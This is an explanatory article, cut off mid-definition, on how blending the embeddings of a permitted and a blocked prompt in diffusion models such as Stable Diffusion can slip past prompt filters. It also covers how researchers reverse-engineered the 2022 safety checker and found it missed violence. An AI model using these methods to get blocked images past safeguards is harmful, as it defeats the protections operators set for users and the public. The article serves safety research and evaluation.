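# Safety-filter leakage in text-to-image diffusion models when safe and unsafe prompts are interpolated

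## How text-to-image systems work and where their safety filters sit

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The model first turns the prompt into a long list of numbers. Interpolation means mixing two such lists in any proportion. Developers usually add safeguards against certain pictures, such as sexual or violent ones. Leakage occurs when a blocked concept still appears in the picture, either because the safeguard let the input through or because it failed to remove the concept from the model.

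Suppose an operator has forbidden its model to draw churches, as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. Someone mixes the numbers that represent "a barn in a field" with those for "a church in a field", six parts barn to four parts church. Nobody has typed a prompt that yields exactly these numbers, but the resulting picture may show a church. Whether a safeguard could have stopped it depends on where that safeguard sits between prompt and picture, and on what information reaches it there.

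### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion, released publicly in August 2022, is the usual test object in this research because anyone can download and examine it. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced its design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computing power. Earlier diffusion models operated directly on pixels. Training the strongest of them took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and much of that computation went into fine detail that no viewer would notice. In the new design, an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images, handles the fine detail, and the diffusion model works only on the compressed image, called the latent.

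According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group behind the first versions, the autoencoder shrinks an image's height and width by a factor of eight. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which holds 786,432 numbers, becomes a 64 by 64 by 4 latent with 16,384 numbers.

The software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pads the list to a fixed length of 77. A text encoder then turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this produces a matrix with 77 rows and 768 columns, called the prompt embedding (Karris, Flores and colleagues, 2025, *Which Way from B to A*). The encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to place texts and images in a shared space, with matching pairs close together and unrelated pairs farther apart. CLIP reduces a text and an image to a single vector each when comparing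 them, but the image generator receives the full prompt embedding, with one vector per token.

The picture starts as a latent of random noise. A second network, the denoiser, takes this latent and the prompt embedding and estimates which part of the latent is noise. The software removes a little of that noise and repeats the procedure, typically for about 50 steps. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the cleaned latent into pixels in a single pass.

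The denoiser learns its trade from captioned pictures. The developers compress a picture, add noise $\epsilon$ that they know exactly, and have the network guess what they added. If $z$ is the noisy latent and $c$ the embedding of the caption, training makes the average of

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z, c) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's guess.

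The embedding enters the denoiser through a mechanism called cross-attention. Each region of the latent produces a query vector, and each token produces a key vector and a value vector. The denoiser mixes the values according to how well the queries and keys match:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. As a building forms in one part of the latent, the row for "church" can get a large weight there and almost none in the sky.

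The rows in this formula don't have to come from real words. Karris and colleagues describe the system as two functions. The first turns a text into a 77-by-768 matrix of numbers, and the second turns such a matrix into an image, with the starting noise and all other settings held fixed. The first function produces only matrices that correspond to some text, but the second accepts any matrix of the right size, including the barn-and-church mixture. If $e_0$ is the barn embedding and $e_1$ is the church embedding, the mixture with interpolation weight $t$ is $(1-t)e_0 + te_1$. In the example, $t$ is 0.4.

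### Guidance

A denoiser that simply takes the prompt as one more input tends to follow it loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the prompt in a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. (For the later releases of Stable Diffusion 1 the share was 10%.) To make a picture, the software asks for both predictions at every step and combines them:

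$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z)]$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale, which Ho and Salimans write as $1 + w$. At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s = 1$ the formula returns the prediction made with the prompt. Larger values go past that prediction by design. CompVis' sample code uses 7.5. If the prediction at some position of the latent is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it, the combined value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50, well above both predictions.

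The difference between the two predictions points roughly towards latents that fit this prompt better than they fit pictures in general. Ho and Salimans compare it to an implicit classifier, but add that with real, imperfect networks it may not correspond to any classifier. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), stronger guidance brings the samples closer to the prompt but makes them less diverse.

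This matters for mixtures because guidance amplifies whatever the embedding contributes. If four parts church shift the prediction slightly towards a steeple, the software multiplies that shift by 7.5 too. This follows from the formula, but finding the mixture at which a steeple appears requires experiments.

### Cosine similarity

Some safeguards have to decide whether two embeddings are close. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

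$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "church" is (3, 4), "chapel" is (4, 3) and "sailing boat" is (4, −3), all of length 5. For church and chapel, the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24. Dividing by the two lengths multiplied together (5 × 5 = 25) gives a similarity of 0.96, nearly the maximum of 1. For church and sailing boat, the products add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

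Mixing church and boat half and half gives (3.5, 0.5), which has a similarity of about 0.71 to church. A filter that blocks everything above 0.7 stops this mixture, but one that blocks everything above 0.8 lets it through. The similarity alone does not show whether a picture made from the mixture contains a church.

### Safeguards before any prompt arrives

The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data. At this stage, developers can inspect the images and captions but don't know what prompts users will write. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1 did not use this safeguard. They trained the model on more than 2.32 billion English image-text pairs from LAION-5B, a dataset scraped from the web. LAION-5B's creators had labelled potentially inappropriate images but had not removed them. In the model card, CompVis warns that the data contain adult material and that the model is not fit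 for use in products without further safety mechanisms.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual material from the denoiser's training data, but they used a text encoder trained on data that had not gone through that filter. *Safe Latent Diffusion*, by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, found that version 1.4 associated certain nationalities with nudity. A two-word prompt combining a country's name with "body" produced nude images over 75% of the time for Japan, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. The paper found weaker associations of this kind in version 2.0.

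Data filtering also has trouble with combinations. A model trained without any pictures of a church on a beach can still draw one, because it has learned churches and beaches separately. Black Forest Labs (2026), which makes the FLUX image models, warns that a user might combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. The company therefore filters out several categories of nude and pornographic material as well as known images of child abuse.

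The next method, concept erasure, changes a trained model's weights so that it stops producing a chosen concept. Bau Lab's *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, for instance, comes with edited copies of the Stable Diffusion 1.4 denoiser, one without the style of Van Gogh and another without that of Thomas Kinkade. The people who edit the weights choose which concept to remove and how to describe it. When a user later runs the model, no component checks the prompt or the image, so safety depends entirely on how far the edit generalizes beyond those descriptions.

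### Prompt filters, and a test of what wording reveals

A prompt filter examines the prompt's text or its embedding before the denoiser starts, so refusing a prompt at this stage saves all the computation needed to generate the image. However, the filter runs before there is an image to check, and the same innocuous wording can produce very different images.

Schramowski and colleagues showed that prompts without toxic wording can still produce inappropriate pictures. In 2023 they published I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of 4,703 prompts written by real users. They searched Lexica, a site that collects Stable Diffusion pictures and their prompts, for 26 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They took up to 250 prompts per keyword and removed duplicates. Perspective, an automatic scorer of toxic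 language, rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but when the researchers generated ten pictures from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, their image classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures. A prompt's toxicity correlated only weakly (0.22) with the share of inappropriate pictures it produced.

The 39% comes from prompts that had probably produced objectionable pictures before, because the researchers picked them using Lexica, which searches by the content of the pictures. It therefore can't be used to estimate what ordinary users get. Perspective is a tool for finding abusive comments, and a filter designed for image prompts would presumably catch more. Still, the result shows that a list of bad words is not an adequate prompt filter.

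A text filter can check the barn prompt and the church prompt, but it can't check a mixture of their embeddings, because the mixture has no text. An embedding filter can check the mixture if the operator runs the filter after the mixing.

### Steering away from a concept during denoising

I2P was also the test for a safeguard that Schramowski and colleagues placed inside the denoising loop. Safe Latent Diffusion runs the denoiser a third time at each step, with a description $c_S$ of what the picture should not contain. Their description was a list of twenty terms that starts with "hate" and ends with "cruelty". With $c_p$ for the user's prompt, the guidance formula becomes

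$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z) - \gamma], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,[\epsilon_\theta(z, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z)]$$

The first part pulls towards the prompt as before, and $\gamma$ pushes away from the list. The factor $\mu$ is set separately for each number in the latent. It is zero wherever the prompt is not leading towards the unwanted description, and the method caps it elsewhere to avoid visible damage. In most settings the correction starts only after a few steps, once the composition of the picture is in place, so that the rest of the picture changes little.

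The researchers tried four strengths, which cut the share of flagged pictures on I2P from 39% to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%. A simpler method, which uses the list in place of the blank prompt in ordinary guidance, got to 18%. The 9% is about as high as the classifiers' own false-alarm rate, so the true share could be much smaller than these classifiers could detect. The strongest setting did worse than the unaltered model on a standard measure of distance from real photographs (18.8 against 14.4, where lower is better), but human raters judged its pictures equal or better in quality about 64% of the time.

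Safe Latent Diffusion works with the developing latent and whatever embedding the user supplies, so in principle it treats a mixture of prompts like any other input, though Schramowski and colleagues did not test mixtures. The method depends entirely on what the model associates with the twenty terms. It cannot steer away from a concept if the list omits it or the model has never connected it with those words. They advised against removing all objectionable material from training data because a model that has learned nothing about a concept cannot steer away from it. Their trial on version 2.0 is in slight tension with that advice, since data filtering and Safe Latent Diffusion together did better than either alone.

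### The output checker of 2022

An output checker is a classifier that takes only the finished picture as input. This is an advantage when prompts are interpolated, because the checker works the same way whether the picture came from a typed prompt or a mixture of embeddings. But it can detect only what its designers built it to detect, and people who run a model on their own computer can leave it out.

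The checker that came with the first public Stable Diffusion is the best-understood example. Its makers published the code without documentation, but *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed how it works. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into a vector. The checker then computes the cosine similarity between this vector and 17 fixed vectors, each of which is CLIP's embedding of a short text for an unwanted concept. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. These values look low compared with the church and chapel in the toy example, but CLIP rarely gives a picture and its caption a similarity near 1. If any of the 17 similarities exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.

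Three more vectors stand for "special care" concepts, all describing children. When a picture comes close to one of them, the checker becomes stricter about the other 17 concepts. Boykis reprints the code for this step in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*; it in effect lowers each threshold by 0.01. A picture that scores 0.185 on a concept with a threshold of 0.19 would normally pass, but if it is also close to a special-care concept, the threshold drops to 0.18 and the checker withholds it. Rando and colleagues describe the same behaviour in their main text, but the pseudocode in their appendix swaps the two cases.

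The developers released only the vectors and kept the words behind them secret. According to the copy of the model card that DeepInfra hosts, this was to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, but the developers told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues ran a long list of words through CLIP and looked for exact matches, much as one might recover a weak password. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, so the checker had no concept for violence or gore.

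Even on sexual content, the safety checker made errors in both directions. It missed some sexual images because a single vector has to summarise everything in the image. It also blocked harmless ones. Boykis got a black square instead of a picture of dolphins. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 images, none of them explicit. It blocked none when the same prompt had Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" instead.

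Contrary to the advice of Schramowski's group, Rando and colleagues concluded that carefully curating the training data would probably prevent misuse far better than any filter on the output.

### What current models use

Developers have largely followed Rando and colleagues' recommendation, though they still use filters. The 2022 checker was soon removed from the standard software. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a thread on the forum of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, users worked out how to add it to version 2.1 by hand. In another thread, *SDXL Safety Checker*, a respondent confirmed that the software for the next major version, SDXL, did not include it.

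Black Forest Labs is a good example of current practice because it publishes both open and hosted models. In October 2026 it announced a 5.6-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026), and on 3 December it announced its newest hosted model (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026). The company commits to filtering harmful and illegal content out of the training data for the whole FLUX family (*Training Data Disclosure*, 2026).

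The company has given more detail for an earlier open model. According to the model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, the company worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that fights online child abuse, to remove known abuse images before training. Several rounds of targeted fine-tuning followed, which, like concept erasure, changes the weights of a trained model. The software for FLUX.2 dev then filters both input and output. According to the same card, the licence requires filters or manual review, and the company reserves the right to check known deployers at random. This requirement is a legal one, and the weights themselves will run without any filter.

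The operator of a hosted model controls every stage, and users cannot switch the filters off. OpenAI reports in the system card for its GPT-Image-2.5 models that it filters training data and uses safety classifiers to keep out explicit material. Black Forest Labs checks prompts, uploaded images and generated images on its hosted service, partly with filters supplied by Hive.

The networks have changed along with the safeguards. FLUX.2 dev, from Black Forest Labs, is a transformer with 32 billion parameters that uses a Mistral language model instead of CLIP as its text encoder. It therefore does not use the 77 by 768 text matrix of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and only new experiments can show whether measurements of how concepts appear in mixtures on the older model also apply to it.

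## What appears when two prompts are interpolated

A concept can appear in a picture even when it makes up less than half of a blended prompt. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) blended pairs of everyday nouns in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A noun with a weight of 0.3 appeared in the pictures for 41% of the pairs, and one with a weight of 0.4 for 71%. The nouns were harmless and the study tested no safeguard, so these figures show only how often a concept appears, not whether it would get past a safeguard. They also depend on how the researchers blended the prompts and on the detector they used to identify what each picture showed.

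### Straight lines and arcs

Linear interpolation, which gave the barn-and-church mixture, moves along the straight line $(1-t)a + tb$ between two vectors $a$ and $b$. If they are equally long but point in different directions, the vectors between them are shorter. For example, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.5, 0.866)$ both have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. Their midpoint, $(0.75, 0.433)$, has length $\sqrt{0.5625 + 0.1875} = 0.866$.

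Spherical interpolation follows the arc between the vectors and so preserves the length. With $\theta$ for the angle between them, the formula is

$$\text{slerp}(a, b; t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,a + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,b$$

At the midpoint of the example both fractions equal 0.5/0.866, or 0.577. The result is (0.866, 0.5), which has length 1 again.

The lost length matters a lot for the starting noise, because the denoiser has learned to start from noise with a variance of 1. Averaging two independent samples halves the variance, so the straight-line midpoint is too weak. Two independent samples of 16,384 numbers each are almost exactly at right angles, so the spherical midpoint multiplies each by about 0.707 before adding them, which brings the variance back to 1. *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore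 uses spherical interpolation for noise, but straight-line interpolation for prompt embeddings.

Papers differ in how they interpolate embeddings. Deckers, Peters and Potthast (2023), in *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts*, prefer the arc for these too. They report that Stable Diffusion returns pictures that are corrupted or have unwanted artefacts when the length of an embedding falls outside a certain range. So not every matrix of the right size works as a prompt, even though the denoiser accepts it. Another way to correct the length is to blend along the straight line and then rescale the result. This gives the same midpoint as the arc but moves unevenly, fastest around the middle. At $t = 0.25$ in the example, the rescaled blend has turned 13.9 degrees, against 15 on the arc. The gap widens with the angle between the embeddings, so a weight of 0.25 can produce slightly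 different blends in papers that use different methods.

### What gets blended

Holding the starting noise fixed and changing only the prompt embedding isolates the effect of the text. Many demonstrations also blend the noise, which makes it harder to tell what changed the picture. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the paper behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) moved along an arc between the CLIP embeddings of two images, and either blended the noise recovered from both images or used one random noise sample throughout. Blending the noise gives a single path whose ends reproduce the original images, while each fixed noise sample gives a different path whose ends generally don't match the originals.

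He et al. instead blended prompts inside the denoiser, in the attention layers that connect the text to the developing image, and their results differ considerably from those of blended embeddings.

One can write a graded series of sentences without any arithmetic, such as "a barn", "a barn with a small steeple", "a church that looks like a barn" and "a church". A prompt filter can check each of these texts, but a blended embedding almost never has a corresponding text to check. A prompt has at most 77 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and each produces one matrix. The line between two embeddings contains infinitely many points, so all but a finite number of them match no prompt. Computers round numbers, which makes the points on the line finite too, but a blend would still have to match some prompt's matrix in all 59,136 entries.

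An interpolated embedding that doesn't correspond to any prompt can still have a recognizable meaning. The image it produces may look just like one from an ordinary prompt, and a sentence may describe that image well.

### Early trials with pairs of words

In the first study of such blends in diffusion models, *Does Stable Diffusion Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Melzi, Peñaloza and Raganato (2023) tested only eight pairs of words, with ten noise samples per pair. For each sample, they used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate an image of each word, three blends at weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and an image from the two words typed together.

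For "duck" and "elephant", three of the ten midpoints combined features of both animals. At 0.25 and 0.75 most pictures simply showed the nearer animal. Other pairs were lopsided. The midpoint of "bumblebee" and "lion" was generally a lion, with a few insect features for those who looked for them. (The word "bumblebee" by itself produced the robot of that name from the *Transformers* films, ten times out of ten.)

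In one series interpolated from "butter" to "fly", the picture changed from butter to a butterfly and then to a fly, though neither prompt mentions a butterfly. Melzi and colleagues called this surprising but did not report how often it happens. This one case shows that a path between two prompts can pass through a third concept. A blend of two permitted prompts might similarly produce a forbidden concept, but this is an inference that the paper did not test.

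Typing two words into one prompt gave different results from blending their embeddings. "Butter fly" produced butterflies and "spider man" always produced the superhero, presumably because these words appeared together in the model's training data. Images generated from the midpoint between the two words' embeddings mostly showed no recognizable blend. Testing both concepts in one prompt is therefore a poor substitute for testing blended embeddings.

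Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2024), in *How to Blend Concepts in Diffusion Models*, compared the embedding midpoint with three methods that don't blend embeddings. One changes the prompt partway through denoising, another alternates between two prompts from step to step, and the last gives different prompts to the two halves of the denoiser. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the balance between the two concepts at the midpoint changed drastically with the noise sample, even though the embedding stayed the same. For "kung fu" and "panda", one midpoint sample was possibly the best blend from any of the four methods, but no other sample they tried came close. Their larger follow-up, *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), used the same model and again found that the noise sample affects the outcome and that no method is best in every case.

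One image per interpolation weight is weak evidence about the path between two prompts. A test needs several images at each weight and many more than eight prompt pairs.

### How often the weaker concept appears

Matsuhira and colleagues selected 1,183 common, easily pictured nouns, drew 1,000 of them at random and formed 1,000 random pairs. They put each noun into the phrase "a photo of a …" and blended the two embeddings in each pair along a straight line. They chose one weight at random for each pair, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They generated ten images from each blend.

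They then used the CLIP score to detect which concepts appeared in 10,000 pictures. This score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and a text that names the concept. They averaged it over 160 phrasings, such as "a bad photo of a …". To set a cutoff, they scored 10,000 pictures against their own prompts and those of other pictures, and chose 0.15, which best separated the two groups. They counted a concept as present in a blend if at least two of its ten pictures passed this cutoff, and they repeated the count with a looser and a stricter rule.

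The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the detector found a noun of the given weight. As a check, the last column gives this percentage for the second noun of each pair at the same weight, again under the two-picture rule.

| Weight of the noun | At least 1 of 10 pictures | At least 2 of 10 | At least 5 of 10 | Second noun, at least 2 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 15 | 1 | 27 |
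| 0.2 | 47 | 31 | 11 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 58 | 41 | 13 | 47 |
| 0.4 | 85 | 71 | 29 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 95 | 72 | 91 |

At a weight of 0.6, the first noun appeared for 98% of the pairs, and at 0.7 and above it appeared for all of them. The percentage rose fastest between weights of 0.3 and 0.5.

At the midpoint, 62% of the pairs had at least two pictures that showed both nouns. The share was 86% when the two nouns could appear in different pictures. Some of the combined pictures were ordinary scenes, such as a calf in a cave. Others merged the two things, such as a spider with an armoured body. Matsuhira and colleagues suggest that scenes are more likely when the two things often occur together in photographs, and mergers are more likely when one noun can serve as an adjective.

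The three counting rules give very different results at low weights. At a weight of 0.1, at least one picture in ten passed for 29% of the pairs, but half of the pictures passed for only 1%. A weak concept therefore appears only in occasional pictures, depending on the noise, which fits what Olearo and colleagues saw. Anyone who generates a single picture per blend will miss most of these cases.

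### How far to trust the count

Each weight had only 101 to 125 pairs, so the margin of error for the 15% at a weight of 0.1 runs from roughly 10 to 23%. The last column of the table shows the same problem. The order of the nouns in each pair was random, so the two columns for the two-picture rule should agree, but at 0.1 they are 15% and 27%. Pooling both nouns gives about 21, 29, 44, 72 and 93% for the five weights, which are probably better estimates than either column.

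A more basic limit is that each pair received only one weight. The figures rise gradually across pairs, which could be because every concept becomes gradually more likely to appear as its weight grows, or because each pair has its own sharp threshold, below which the concept never appears, and these thresholds are spread out. Distinguishing the two explanations would require testing the same pairs at all the weights. The difference matters for safeguards because a sharp threshold would give an operator a definite point to look for.

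Random false alarms by the detector cannot explain most of the detections at a weight of 0.1. Matsuhira and colleagues did not report results for a weight of 0, where every detection would be a false alarm, but the effect of random errors can be estimated. Suppose the detector wrongly detected the first noun in 7% of pictures, at random. Two or more pictures in ten would then pass for 15% of the pairs, which matches the first noun's reported figure at 0.1. However, at least one picture would pass for 52% of the pairs, and the reported figure is 29%. With a false-alarm rate low enough to fit the 29%, two or more pictures would pass for only about 4% of the pairs.

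False alarms could explain more of the detected blends if they cluster in certain pairs. For example, pictures of a beach usually contain the ocean even when nobody blends "ocean" into the prompt, though this should be rare with random pairs. The detector's scores and the tested model's text encoder also came from the same version of CLIP, so the detector may respond to traces of a concept that a person would not recognize. Matsuhira and colleagues warn that their detector tends to err on abstract pictures. In a second experiment, with embeddings for made-up words, the setting with the highest rate of blends (71%) also produced very abstract pictures, and they suspect that this inflated the rate.

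The prompts were simple and all began with "a photo of a", so the rows for these words hardly differed between the two embeddings, and the blending affected only the rows after them. Matsuhira and colleagues suspect that the start and end markers of the text do most to determine which concepts appear. The end marker is the better candidate, because the start marker's row is the same for every prompt, as Karris and colleagues point out, and so cannot determine whether a calf or a cave appears.

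Most of the pairs combined unrelated things. The curve averages over these pairs, so it does not give the weight at which a steeple appears on a barn. Two buildings have much more in common than a suit of armour and a spider, which could make the transition earlier or later.

### Which token goes with which

A straight-line blend mixes two prompt embeddings row by row. When both prompts follow the template "a photo of a …", corresponding words line up, but in longer prompts they may not. For example, blending "a church in a field" with "in a field stands an old barn" mixes "church" with "a", and "in" with "field".

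Karris and colleagues realized that the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.5 gives no reason to respect this order. Cross-attention produces a weighted sum of the tokens' values, with weights that depend on their keys. If someone shuffles the rows of the embedding, each key moves together with its value. The sum has the same terms in a different order, so the picture stays the same. (Word order still matters, because the text encoder has already written it into the numbers of each row.)

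An embedding is therefore better thought of as a cloud of 77 points than as a list, and one may choose which point of the first cloud travels to which point of the second. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that finds the cheapest such pairing. If $x_i$ are the rows of one embedding, $y_i$ those of the other and $\sigma$ a way of pairing them, the distance between the clouds is

$$W_2 = \min_\sigma \left( \sum_{i=1}^{77} \lVert x_i - y_{\sigma(i)} \rVert^2 \right)^{1/2}$$

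Once the pairing is fixed, each row moves to its partner along a straight line. In a small example with one number per row, the first prompt has rows 0 and 10, and the second has rows 9 and 1. Pairing them in order sends 0 to 9 and 10 to 1, a total distance of $\sqrt{81 + 81} = 12.7$, and the halfway rows are 4.5 and 5.5, which resemble neither prompt. The best pairing sends 0 to 1 and 10 to 9, a total distance of 1.4, and the halfway rows are 0.5 and 9.5, which are close to both prompts.

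Karris and colleagues tested whether shorter paths give smoother series of pictures, using 10,000 pairs of image captions, 1,000 from each of ten levels of similarity. People had rated similarity from 0 to 5 by comparing the captioned images. For each pair of captions, the researchers generated three series of pictures from the same noise, using the best pairing, the plain order and a random pairing. They then compared neighbouring pictures with LPIPS, a network that scores how different two pictures look.

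The best pairing was significantly smoother than the plain order for all groups with a similarity of 2.5 or higher. For less similar captions, there was no significant difference. Each group had 1,000 pairs, so even a small improvement would be statistically significant, and the result does not mean that the plain order is bad. But the similar captions matter more here, because a safe and an unsafe prompt may differ by only a word or two.

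In some series, the plain order and the random pairing also produced objects that belonged to neither prompt. Karris and colleagues picked their illustrations from pairs with large differences between the methods, so the illustrations may be unusual. They conclude that a blend of two embeddings from one class is more likely to stay in that class with the best pairing. This is plausible, but LPIPS does not measure which objects a picture contains, and they did not count objects. The best pairing may be close to the plain order for the prompts of Matsuhira and colleagues, because their sentences differ only in the noun.

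### Different routes between the same prompts

Karris et al. changed the path between two embeddings. The method of He et al. instead changes how the denoiser uses the embeddings, and so produces quite different images from the same two prompts.

They began with a short proof. The denoiser computes its keys by multiplying the embedding by a fixed matrix, and its values by multiplying it by another. A blend of two embeddings therefore gives exactly the same blend of their keys and values. If $K_0, V_0$ belong to the first prompt and $K_1, V_1$ to the second, the layer computes

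$$\text{Attn}\big(Q,\ (1-t)K_0 + tK_1,\ (1-t)V_0 + tV_1\big)$$

One could also run attention separately for both prompts and blend the results:

$$(1-t)\,\text{Attn}(Q, K_0, V_0) + t\,\text{Attn}(Q, K_1, V_1)$$

The two formulas agree at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ but differ in between, because the softmax that turns matches into weights is not linear. Suppose a region of the picture matches two tokens with scores of 4 and 0 under the first prompt, and 0 and 0 under the second. The first token then gets a weight of 0.98 under the first prompt and 0.50 under the second. Averaging these weights gives 0.74, while averaging the scores first gives 2 and 0, and therefore a weight of 0.88.

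Besides cross-attention, the denoiser has self-attention layers, in which regions of the picture exchange information with each other. When He et al. replaced the keys and values of one picture with those of another in the self-attention layers, the layout closely followed the other picture. The same replacement in the cross-attention layers did not have this effect. Blending only the text therefore leaves the layout free to vary.

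AID blends both cross-attention and self-attention. In the self-attention layers it also keeps the picture's own keys and values, because pictures came out badly without them. In an interpolation from "an apple" to "a bed", blending embeddings produced a picture in which the apple was no longer clear, while AID kept it recognizable.

The tests of AID used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with random pairs of conditions and seven pictures per series. For class names from CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, the version of AID that blends attention results reduced the average difference between neighbouring pictures from 0.36 to 0.29. A measure of the distance between the blended pictures and ordinary ones fell from 118 to 51. People also overwhelmingly preferred the series from AID. These results show that the in-between pictures depend on the interpolation method as well as the two prompts,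 but they don't measure how often a given concept appears.

A variant of AID takes a third prompt that describes what should appear between the two original prompts and feeds it into the cross-attention layers. The user can then choose among several paths with the same endpoints. Because what appears depends on the path, not finding a concept on one path gives little assurance about the others.

He et al. also noticed that equal steps in the weight do not produce equal changes in the picture, which may barely change over a long stretch of the path and then change a lot in one small step. Spacing the weights unevenly, with no other change, raised their smoothness score for blended embeddings from 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 means perfectly even steps. A test at weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on could therefore miss a narrow range in which a concept appears.

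### Newer text encoders

All the experiments so far used models with a single CLIP text encoder. Later models encode prompts differently, which affects the arguments as well as the numbers. According to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025), the Stable Diffusion 3 series combines the outputs of two CLIP encoders with that of T5, a language model. FLUX.1 uses T5 for its token vectors and CLIP only for a summary of the whole prompt. Interpolating between prompts on these models therefore requires blending the outputs of more than one encoder.

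The smallest FLUX.2 model uses Qwen3, another language model. According to *ImageTTS* (2026), which adapts this FLUX.2 model to produce speech, the model processes text and image tokens together and attaches position codes to them. The proof that row order does not matter assumes cross-attention without such codes, so it does not apply here. Blending embeddings is also no longer equivalent to blending keys and values, because the text vectors change from layer to layer as they interact with the image.

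Results for these models concern smoothness. In *Token-to-Token Alignment of Text Embeddings for Semantic Blending*, Huberman, Mokady and colleagues (2026) found that direct blending gives abrupt and often incoherent transitions in FLUX.2 Klein and in FIBO, whose text encoder is the language model SmolLM3. Like Karris and colleagues, they attribute this to how tokens are paired. If two prompts describe the same scene, but one starts with a man and the other with the ginger cat in his arms, their tokens do not line up.

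The remedy prepares the prompts in two stages before blending them along a straight line. A language model first rewrites both prompts as descriptions with the same fields in the same order, for example for objects and lighting. The method then matches the most similar token vectors within each field, and one token can correspond to a mixture of several. In a test on 540 image edits, each at six strengths, the full method reduced a measure of unevenness from 1.16 to 0.53. The pictures also moved more clearly in the intended direction (0.39 against 0.19). Matching the tokens without rewriting the prompts scored 0.05 on direction, worse than direct blending. The test edited existing pictures, which constrain the result more than a text prompt does.

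Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, had more success with simple arithmetic on FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image-Edit, an image-editing model. They add a multiple of a direction to a prompt's embedding, such as the average difference between "smiling" and "frowning" over many pairs of sentences. Linear interpolation similarly adds $t(e_1 - e_0)$ to the first embedding, but their direction isolates one attribute, and they add it only to the tokens that a language model has picked as relevant. Adding it to the first token alone did little, and adding it to all tokens changed too much of the picture.

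The change was smooth only within a limited range of strengths. Below that range the picture barely changed, and above it the picture drifted away from the original. The range differed from concept to concept, so a search procedure generates about 14 pictures to find it. The method also fails if the model cannot draw both ends of the change. For example, the model drew a hand with five fingers even when the prompt specified six.

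Neither of these studies counted how often a concept appears at each weight, and nobody seems to have repeated the count by Matsuhira and colleagues on a model with a T5 or Qwen3 encoder. The abrupt transitions that Huberman and colleagues describe suggest that the resulting curve could be steeper than the one for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they don't indicate the weight at which it would rise.

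## What counts as safety-filter leakage

In the noun-pair test, a noun with a weight of 0.4 appeared for 71% of the pairs, but a filter that refuses every blend at weights of 0.3 or higher would have blocked all of those pictures. Leakage at each weight along a path therefore depends on both whether the safeguard lets the blend through and whether the concept then appears.

### Leak interval and leak rate

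Let $F(t)$ be 1 if a prompt filter passes the blend at weight $t$ and 0 if it blocks the blend. Let $p(t)$ be the probability, over random starting noise, that the detector finds the blocked concept in a picture made from that blend with the filter off. A leak occurs at $t$ when the filter passes the blend and the detector finds the concept in the picture.

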